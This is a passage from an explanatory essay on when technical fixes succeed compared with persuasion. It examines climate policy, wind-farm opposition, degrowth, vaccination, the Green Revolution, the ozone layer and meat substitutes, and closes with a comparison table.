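These experiments tested ordinary people, but governments and oil companies are the bigger concern. A minister can set a target for 2050 that relies on machines nobody has built at scale, and will no longer be in office if those machines aren't ready in time. Many of the scenarios that met the Paris Agreement's temperature goals assumed that later generations would remove billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In 2016 the climate researchers Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called this reliance on future removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". The effect on governments is also the hardest to test, because we can't observe whether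 they would have cut emissions faster without these promises.

### Neighbours who object

Rooftop solar panels need only one household's consent, but a wind farm or a power line changes the view for thousands of people who may get nothing from it. Leah Stokes and colleagues found that about 17% of American wind projects between 2000 and 2016 met significant opposition, though the protests typically involved only a few dozen people.

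A few dozen objectors can block a wind farm if the rules give them a veto. From 2015 to 2024, planning rules in England allowed even slight local opposition to stop an onshore wind farm, and developers almost gave up building them. In government surveys over the same period, most people supported onshore wind. Changing the law did more here than a campaign to win over the remaining objectors could have.

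Paying neighbours does not always win their support for wind farms. For about a decade, Denmark made wind developers offer local residents at least a fifth of the shares in a project, and some residents saw the offer as a bribe. Governments also cannot simply override opponents. According to Skeptical Science's *Solar, wind, and EVs have knocked out a doomsday climate scenario*, in climate researchers' new high-emissions scenario, countries abandon climate policy for lack of public support, partly because of opposition to local wind farms.

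### Ecomodernism and degrowth

Ecomodernists think people can keep getting richer while doing less damage to nature. *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015) calls for dense cities, intensive farming and abundant clean energy, including nuclear power. Their best evidence is that 35 countries have cut emissions over the past decade while their economies grew, according to New Atlas. Countries can lower their reported emissions by importing goods instead of making them, but in Britain and several other countries emissions have fallen even when researchers count imports.

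Supporters of degrowth want rich countries to deliberately use less energy and fewer materials. They would protect living standards through shorter working hours, better public services and more equal incomes. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel studied 11 rich countries that cut emissions while their economies grew between 2013 and 2019. At the rates those countries achieved, they would need more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95%.

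That calculation is a fair criticism of complacency, but it projects a few years of progress two centuries ahead. Those years ended before electric cars became common, and solar generation has more than tripled since. Ecomodernists can make the opposite mistake of assuming that fast growth in solar power will soon spread to everything else. The Energy Transitions Commission notes that clean electricity met only about 40% of growth in total energy demand in 2025, and that the world is heading for about 2.5°C of warming.

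Degrowth's supporters can also cite a 2020 study in which Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimated that ten billion people could have good housing, health care, schooling and transport in 2050 with less than 40% of the energy the world uses now. But this would require the best available technology everywhere and far more equal consumption than any modern country has had. The researchers showed that degrowth need not mean misery, but not how to bring these changes about. Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh reviewed 561 studies of degrowth in 2024 and judged that almost 90% were opinion rather than analysis.

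In the Kaya example, stopping economic growth reduces the yearly fall needed in emissions per unit of income from 10.6% to 8.8%. The actual fall in 2025 was 2.6%, so ending growth would close less than a quarter of the gap, even if clean technology kept improving as fast in a stagnant economy. Germany's solar law needed a coalition partner with 6.7% of the vote, whereas degrowth would have to win elections in countries where voters routinely punish governments for a recession.

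## How have the two routes fared on disease, hunger, the ozone layer and meat?

Nobody yet knows how the effort to stop climate change will end, but efforts on some other worldwide problems are further along. Smallpox has been eradicated, the ozone layer is recovering, and famine kills far fewer people than it did around 1960, but people are eating more meat than ever. All four problems had a technical fix, so comparing them helps show when such fixes work.

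### Three rules for technical fixes

In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules in the journal *Nature* for predicting when a technical fix will succeed. They derived the rules by comparing vaccination with teaching children to read. Researchers have long studied both, and vaccination has improved enormously, but Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that reading lessons work better than they did a century ago.

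- The technology must contain most of the link between cause and effect. A vaccine does nearly all the work once it is in the child's arm, and ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* quotes Sarewitz and Nelson's remark that it succeeds despite a "notoriously dysfunctional" American health system. A reading scheme works only through a teacher. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, adds that the best method depends heavily on the context, so researchers have never agreed on one.
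- People must be able to judge the results by criteria that hardly anyone disputes. Parents, doctors, schools and insurers can all tell whether children are still catching measles, which makes it easier for them to work together. This is a stricter test than Weinberg's, since he mostly asked whether the device worked.
- Research must improve a standard technical core that already exists. Edward Jenner made the first vaccine in 1796 by following up a piece of dairy folklore, and researchers have been improving on it ever since. Reading teachers have nothing equivalent.

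Sarewitz and Nelson also applied their rules to climate change, with poor results. They recommended concentrating research on machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air instead of on low-carbon energy. Since then solar power has become cheap, while the machines have removed almost no carbon dioxide. Their choice was understandable, because such a machine acts directly on the cause of warming and anyone can weigh what it collects. But the third rule should probably have led them to solar panels, because factories had been making silicon solar cells for decades and there was no cheap standard carbon-removal machine to improve.

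### Smallpox, measles and refusal

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. When the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign in 1967, there were still 10–15 million cases a year. The last person to catch the disease naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and recovered. The whole campaign cost about $300 million.

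The vaccine was unusually easy to use. One dose protected most people for years, and the freeze-dried version survived a month of tropical heat. A new two-pronged needle, which volunteers could learn to use in minutes, made the supply go four times as far. The virus also had no animal host, and its rash was easy to recognize.

Eradication did not require everyone to agree. If one patient would infect *R* others in a population where nobody is immune, an outbreak shrinks once

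share of people immune > 1 − 1 ÷ *R*

For smallpox, *R* was about 5, so the disease would die out if more than 80% of people were immune. In practice the WHO often succeeded with fewer people immune. In 1966 the American doctor William Foege was short of vaccine in Nigeria, so he vaccinated only the people around each case, and the outbreak stopped. The method worked elsewhere too, but it took a huge amount of work. In India, health workers repeatedly searched more than 100 million homes and paid rewards to people who reported cases. The historian Paul Greenough has documented that some teams in South Asia broke into houses and vaccinated people by force. The campaign also needed Cold War rivals to cooperate. The Soviet Union proposed it and donated more than a billion doses, and the United States supplied money and experts.

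Measles is much more infectious than smallpox. With an *R* of about 15, some 93% of people must be immune for it to die out. Two doses protect about 97% of those who get them, so roughly 96% of people need both. Smallpox could have died out even if one person in seven had refused the vaccine, but for measles the limit is about one in 25.

The measles vaccine has been a great success. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, reports that measles killed more than 2.6 million people in 1963 and 95,000 in 2017. But in the United States, the share of children starting school with both doses fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25. Even this small decline matters because refusers tend to live near each other. In the Texas county where a large outbreak began in 2025, nearly 18% of children starting school had a vaccine exemption. The United States had more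 than 2,000 measles cases that year, and two unvaccinated children in Texas died.

Pielke points out that the success of vaccines weakens the second rule. The United States had almost 58,000 cases of polio in one year in the early 1950s and none in 2000, so most parents have never seen the disease and have to trust that the vaccine is beneficial. Weinberg's word "metastable" describes this situation well.

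Some people miss vaccines without having refused them. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that 6% of young children in villages in Rajasthan were fully immunised. The figure was 18% where they ran reliable monthly clinics, and 39% where the clinics also gave parents a kilogram of lentils for each visit. Persuasion alone raises vaccination rates less. Katherine Milkman and colleagues found that text messages raised flu vaccination by about two percentage points on average in a trial with 47,000 American patients.

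Laws can do more. California stopped accepting personal and religious objections to school vaccine requirements in 2016, and the share of children starting school with all the required vaccines rose from 90.4% in 2014–15 to 95.6% in 2016–17. Some of the rise came from schools enforcing older rules, and medical exemptions roughly tripled, presumably because some parents found a sympathetic doctor. A gain of a few percentage points matters a great deal for measles because vaccination rates are so close to the herd immunity threshold, but it would hardly matter for most other problems.

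### Hunger

In 1965, with India short of grain, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri asked people to skip one meal a week. Many did, and restaurants closed on Monday evenings, but the poorest Indians had no meals to spare. Someone who eats two meals a day and skips one a week saves at most 7% of their food, and less if they eat more at other meals.

A year later the government imported 18,000 tonnes of seed for a new kind of wheat from Mexico. Farmers had gained little from adding fertiliser to traditional wheat, because the heavier heads made the tall stalks fall over. The American plant breeder Norman Borlaug had crossed Mexican wheat with a short Japanese variety to produce plants that stayed upright and put more of their growth into grain. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Breeders in the Philippines did much the same for rice, and people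 began to call the result the Green Revolution.

Farmers worldwide now get about three times as much cereal from a hectare as in 1961, and the land they use for cereals has grown by less than a fifth. Fertiliser and irrigation account for much of the higher yield. Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender estimated that new crop varieties alone raised yields of food crops in developing countries by 44% between 1965 and 2010.

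Millions of farmers had to adopt the seeds, but they already wanted bigger harvests. They also needed water, fertiliser and a buyer, so the Indian government subsidised water and fertiliser and guaranteed a price for the grain. Much of Africa had little irrigation and poor roads, and its farmers grew crops such as sorghum and cassava that the early breeders had mostly ignored. Cereal yields in sub-Saharan Africa are still below two tonnes per hectare, less than half the world average. The seed met the first rule only in part, because a bigger harvest also depended on things like irrigation, fertiliser and roads.

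Some of the side effects came from the subsidies as much as from the seeds. Punjab's farmers get free electricity for their pumps and take about one and a half times as much groundwater each year as rain replaces. In Indonesia, heavily subsidised insecticide killed the spiders that ate a rice pest called the brown planthopper, and the pest multiplied. The government banned 57 insecticides for use on rice in 1986 and then phased out the subsidy, and harvests kept growing.

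A larger harvest also does not guarantee that everyone eats. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen calculated that Bengal's food supply in the famine year of 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Yet two to three million people died. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice much faster than the wages of farm labourers. If wages rise by a quarter while the price of rice quadruples, a day's work buys less than a third as much rice as before, however much rice the shops have.

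Critics such as the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda think that Sen trusted poor statistics and that Bengal really was short of rice. They may be right about 1943, but Sen had other cases. In Bangladesh, more food was available per person in 1974, when there was a famine, than in the years just before and after. Conversely, the Indian state of Maharashtra had no famine after a terrible drought in 1972–73. The government gave paid work to nearly five million people at the peak, so they could buy food brought in from elsewhere.

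Sen's finding counts against Buckminster Fuller's hope that abundance would make politics obsolete. Farmers produce roughly 3,000 calories a day for every person on Earth, but the United Nations estimated that 673 million people went hungry in 2024. International monitors confirmed famines in Gaza and Sudan in 2025, and in both places war had kept food from people, a problem that better seeds can do little to solve. Production still mattered, because without higher yields the world would have had only enough grain for three billion of its eight billion people.

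### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) began as a technical fix. Early refrigerators used poisonous gases, and leaks sometimes killed whole families. In 1928 the American chemist Thomas Midgley found a nonflammable, nontoxic replacement in CFCs. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light.

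Consumers responded quickly. Richard Benedick, who later led the American negotiators, wrote that the American market for spray cans fell by nearly two-thirds before the government banned CFCs in most of them in 1978. That is a far larger change than persuasion achieved in any of the household energy trials. But shoppers gave up almost nothing, because they could switch to a pump spray or a roll-on deodorant that cost no more and worked about as well.

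The boycott did not solve the problem. Nobody could buy a refrigerator without CFCs, and most other countries kept using them in sprays. By the mid-1980s world production was growing again.

Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol before substitutes for CFCs in refrigeration were ready, although people often cite it as a treaty that was easy because substitutes already existed. Substitutes did exist for spray cans. For refrigeration, chemists at DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had identified promising compounds in the 1970s, but the company largely stopped work on them around 1980 because it saw no market for something more expensive. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if governments created the demand. In September 1987, 24 countries agreed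 in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The new refrigerants reached the market in the early 1990s, by which time governments had tightened the treaty to a complete phase-out.

Some replacements turned out to be cheaper than CFCs, though nobody had looked very hard for such savings before the treaty. The Canadian company Nortel had used CFCs to clean circuit boards, and found ways to make boards that didn't need that cleaning. It spent about $1 million on the change and saved about $4 million.

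Governments had an unusually strong selfish reason to agree. The economist Scott Barrett cites official American estimates that phasing out CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $1.4 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country joined in. Climate policy has never looked nearly as attractive to a country acting alone. Richer countries also paid poorer ones to replace CFCs and gave them ten extra years to do it.

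Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and together they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. Households buying new refrigerators did not need to know about the treaty or the ozone layer. According to the UN's 2022 assessment, the ozone layer should recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

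Two problems remained. The first was cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012, and other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell sharply after the discovery. The second was that the main replacements, hydrofluorocarbons, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too. In 1992 the campaign group Greenpeace had helped a struggling East German factory develop a refrigerator that used neither kind of gas, and collected about 70,000 orders for it. Other manufacturers followed, and refrigerators of this type are now common in most of the world.

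### Asking people to eat less meat

Livestock farming produces greenhouse gases, takes up land, makes new pandemics more likely and causes a great deal of animal suffering. People choose what to eat several times a day, so a campaign against meat has to influence their choices over and over.

Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, pooled 112 interventions from 41 randomised studies with about 87,000 participants. They included only studies that measured what people ate at least a day after the intervention began, because someone who chooses a vegetarian lunch may eat more meat at dinner. The interventions included leaflets, documentaries, lectures, menu changes and signs about how popular the veggie burger was.

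The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, or 0.01 after correcting for publication bias. If people ate ten portions of meat a week on average, with a standard deviation of five, the first figure would mean one portion fewer every three weeks, and the second one fewer every 20 weeks. Appeals about health and the environment did slightly better (0.08 and 0.09) than appeals about animals (0.03). Moving the vegetarian option to a more prominent place may work better, but only three estimates tested this.

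When Green and colleagues added 35 estimates from studies that narrowly missed their standards, the average effect rose to 0.20, which may explain why earlier reviews reached more optimistic conclusions. Studies that targeted only red and processed meat found a larger effect (0.25), but they did not measure whether people ate more chicken instead. Replacing beef with chicken helps the climate but is bad for animals, because it takes far more chickens than cows to produce the same amount of meat.

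Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, praises the analysis for its open data but objects that it left out small studies, used only one outcome from each intervention and relied on guesswork where papers reported too little. For example, when a paper said only that an effect was not significant, Green and colleagues entered it as 0.01. This could lower the average slightly but seems unlikely to hide a large effect, because 95 of the 112 results were not statistically significant in the original papers, according to Humane and Sustainable Food Lab's *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*.

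A small effect can still be good value. At one American college, Andrew Jalil and colleagues replaced an economics lecture with one on meat, health and the climate, and students were still eating less meat three years later. A reader of the lab's summary noted that this cost about $14 per tonne of emissions avoided. Seth Ariel Green replied that he would recommend expanding it immediately if he knew how, but that it depends on professors giving up a lecture. He expects appetite drugs such as semaglutide to change diets more than any of the methods in his analysis.

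### Replacing it

The alternative is to make something people like as much as meat. Many of its supporters hope that most people will switch once plant-based meat matches meat on price, taste and convenience. Peacock (2023), in *Price-, Taste-, and Convenience-Competitive Plant-Based Meat Would Not Currently Replace Meat*, argues that most people would not.

Some of the evidence comes from surveys in which people choose from an imaginary menu. In a Canadian survey that described all the burgers as tasting the same, 70% chose beef and 25% chose the plant-based burger when prices were equal, but only 8% believed the burgers would taste the same. In a similar Swedish study, just 11% chose the plant-based burger. The figure was much higher, at 41%, in a survey of 27 countries, but respondents were also told that the two were equally nutritious, and they had to choose a burger. Real sales have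 been modest too. Plant-based hot dogs made up about 8% of Ikea's hot dog sales in 2019, although they cost no more than the meat ones. The plant-based Impossible Burger made up about 15% of burger sales at a sample of Burger King restaurants, where it usually cost slightly more than beef, and about 20% at the chain Umami Burger in the six weeks after its launch there.

Sales figures do not show how much meat the substitutes replaced. In a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, a dining hall began serving plant-based mince to students who had prepaid for the term, so the price was the same whatever they ate. At the burrito counter, 26% of customers chose the mince, but the share choosing vegetables fell from 15% to 7%, so some of them had switched from vegetables rather than steak. Across the whole hall, the mince went into 11.4% of main dishes, while the share containing beef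 fell by only about 3.2 percentage points compared with two other halls, or about three fewer beef dishes for every ten made with the mince.

Even that may overstate the effect of the new mince, because the hall serving it became busier and the other two became quieter, which suggests that students who liked the idea had switched halls. When Peacock combined the data from all three halls, the share of dishes with beef had fallen by 0.3 percentage points. The university was also running an advertising campaign and putting carbon labels on the menu, so the change cannot all be attributed to the mince.

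Peacock published an updated, peer-reviewed version in 2026 with the same conclusion. That conclusion seems right about people today, but it is less informative about the long run, because the products in these studies were close to meat, not identical to it, and nobody has observed a generation that grew up with a cheap equivalent. Some supporters also say they only ever thought equal price and taste were necessary, not sufficient.

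Recent sales of plant-based meat offer some support to both sides. Battle, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *2026 State of the Industry report*, put worldwide retail sales of plant-based meat and seafood at $6.6 billion in 2025, three times the 2015 figure before adjusting for inflation. That is still less than 1% of what the world spends on meat. In the United States, shoppers have often had to pay two to four times as much for the plant-based version. AgFunderNews' *US alt-meat slump continues, but plant protein gains traction in beverages* reports that US retail sales fell 10% in 2025 to $1 billion.

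Astley, in *Europe's plant-based food retail market grows as prices become more competitive*, describes a narrowing price gap with animal products and growing volumes for plant-based foods as a whole in six European countries. Plant-based meat did worse than the rest in some of these countries, and Just Food reports that its volumes fell by 9.4% in Britain and 10.7% in the Netherlands. Plant-based milk has done much better and makes up 9.2% of all milk sold in German shops. People may care less about what they put in their coffee than about what they eat as a main course.

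Cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells, might avoid some of this resistance because it is meat. The first burger cost €250,000 in 2013. In December 2025, the Dutch company behind it said it had cut costs by a factor of 100,000. *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* (Friedrich, 2026) converts this to about €8 a pound, which is based on the company's estimate of its costs and is not a retail price. Friedrich founded the Good Food Institute, which promotes such products. Nobody was producing cultivated meat for sale in the United States as of April 2026, according to *Cell-cultured meat remains focus of new laws and legislation across the Midwest* (CSG Midwest, 2026).

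Governments have started banning cultivated meat anyway. Fortune (2024) reported that Italy banned its sale in late 2023. *Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation* (Stone, Christopherson and Whitest) shows bans in eight American states, three of them temporary. Quartz's *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy* quotes Florida's governor as saying he was protecting people from a "global elite" that wanted to make them eat it. Mississippi's legislature voted unanimously for its ban, and selling cultivated meat there can lead to three months in jail. In March 2026, EU policymakers agreed to stop makers of meat substitutes from using the word "meat" and 31 related terms.

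Sarewitz and Nelson's rules help explain the trouble with meat substitutes. A substitute can provide meat's protein and most of its flavour, but not what meat means to people at a barbecue or a family dinner. There is also no agreed test of success, because people disagree about whether eating fewer animals is an improvement. A farmer, for example, may see it as the end of a livelihood. Pielke quotes Sarewitz and Nelson's view that a good fix lets people keep the different values that get in the way of other solutions. CFC-free refrigerators did that. Cultivated meat was supposed to do the same, but it has become a symbol of the values its opponents reject.

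Laws about how farmers treat animals may be more promising than persuasion or substitutes, at least for reducing suffering. In 2018, 63% of Californian voters backed a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces, though most of those voters presumably ate such products. They had to decide only once, and the ban applied to every shop in the state without requiring anyone to stop eating meat.

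| | Did the technology exist? | Who had to cooperate? | How often? | What was left unsolved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Yes, since 1796 for smallpox and 1963 for measles | Governments, health workers and most families: about 80% for smallpox, 96% for measles | Once for smallpox, twice per child for measles, in every generation | Smallpox: nothing in nature. Measles: refusal and poor access |
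| Hunger | Partly. Breeders had to adapt wheat and rice, and did less for African crops | Millions of farmers who stood to gain, and governments that paid for water and fertiliser | Every season | Poverty, war, falling groundwater and pollution |
| Ozone layer | For spray cans, yes. For refrigerators, only after the treaty | A few chemical companies and nearly every government | A few rounds of negotiation, then continuous monitoring | Some cheating, and replacements that warm the planet |
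| Meat | Plant-based, yes, but it is rarely as cheap or as well liked. Cultivated, not at commercial scale | Billions of eaters, and legislators who are often hostile | Several times a day | Nearly all of it |
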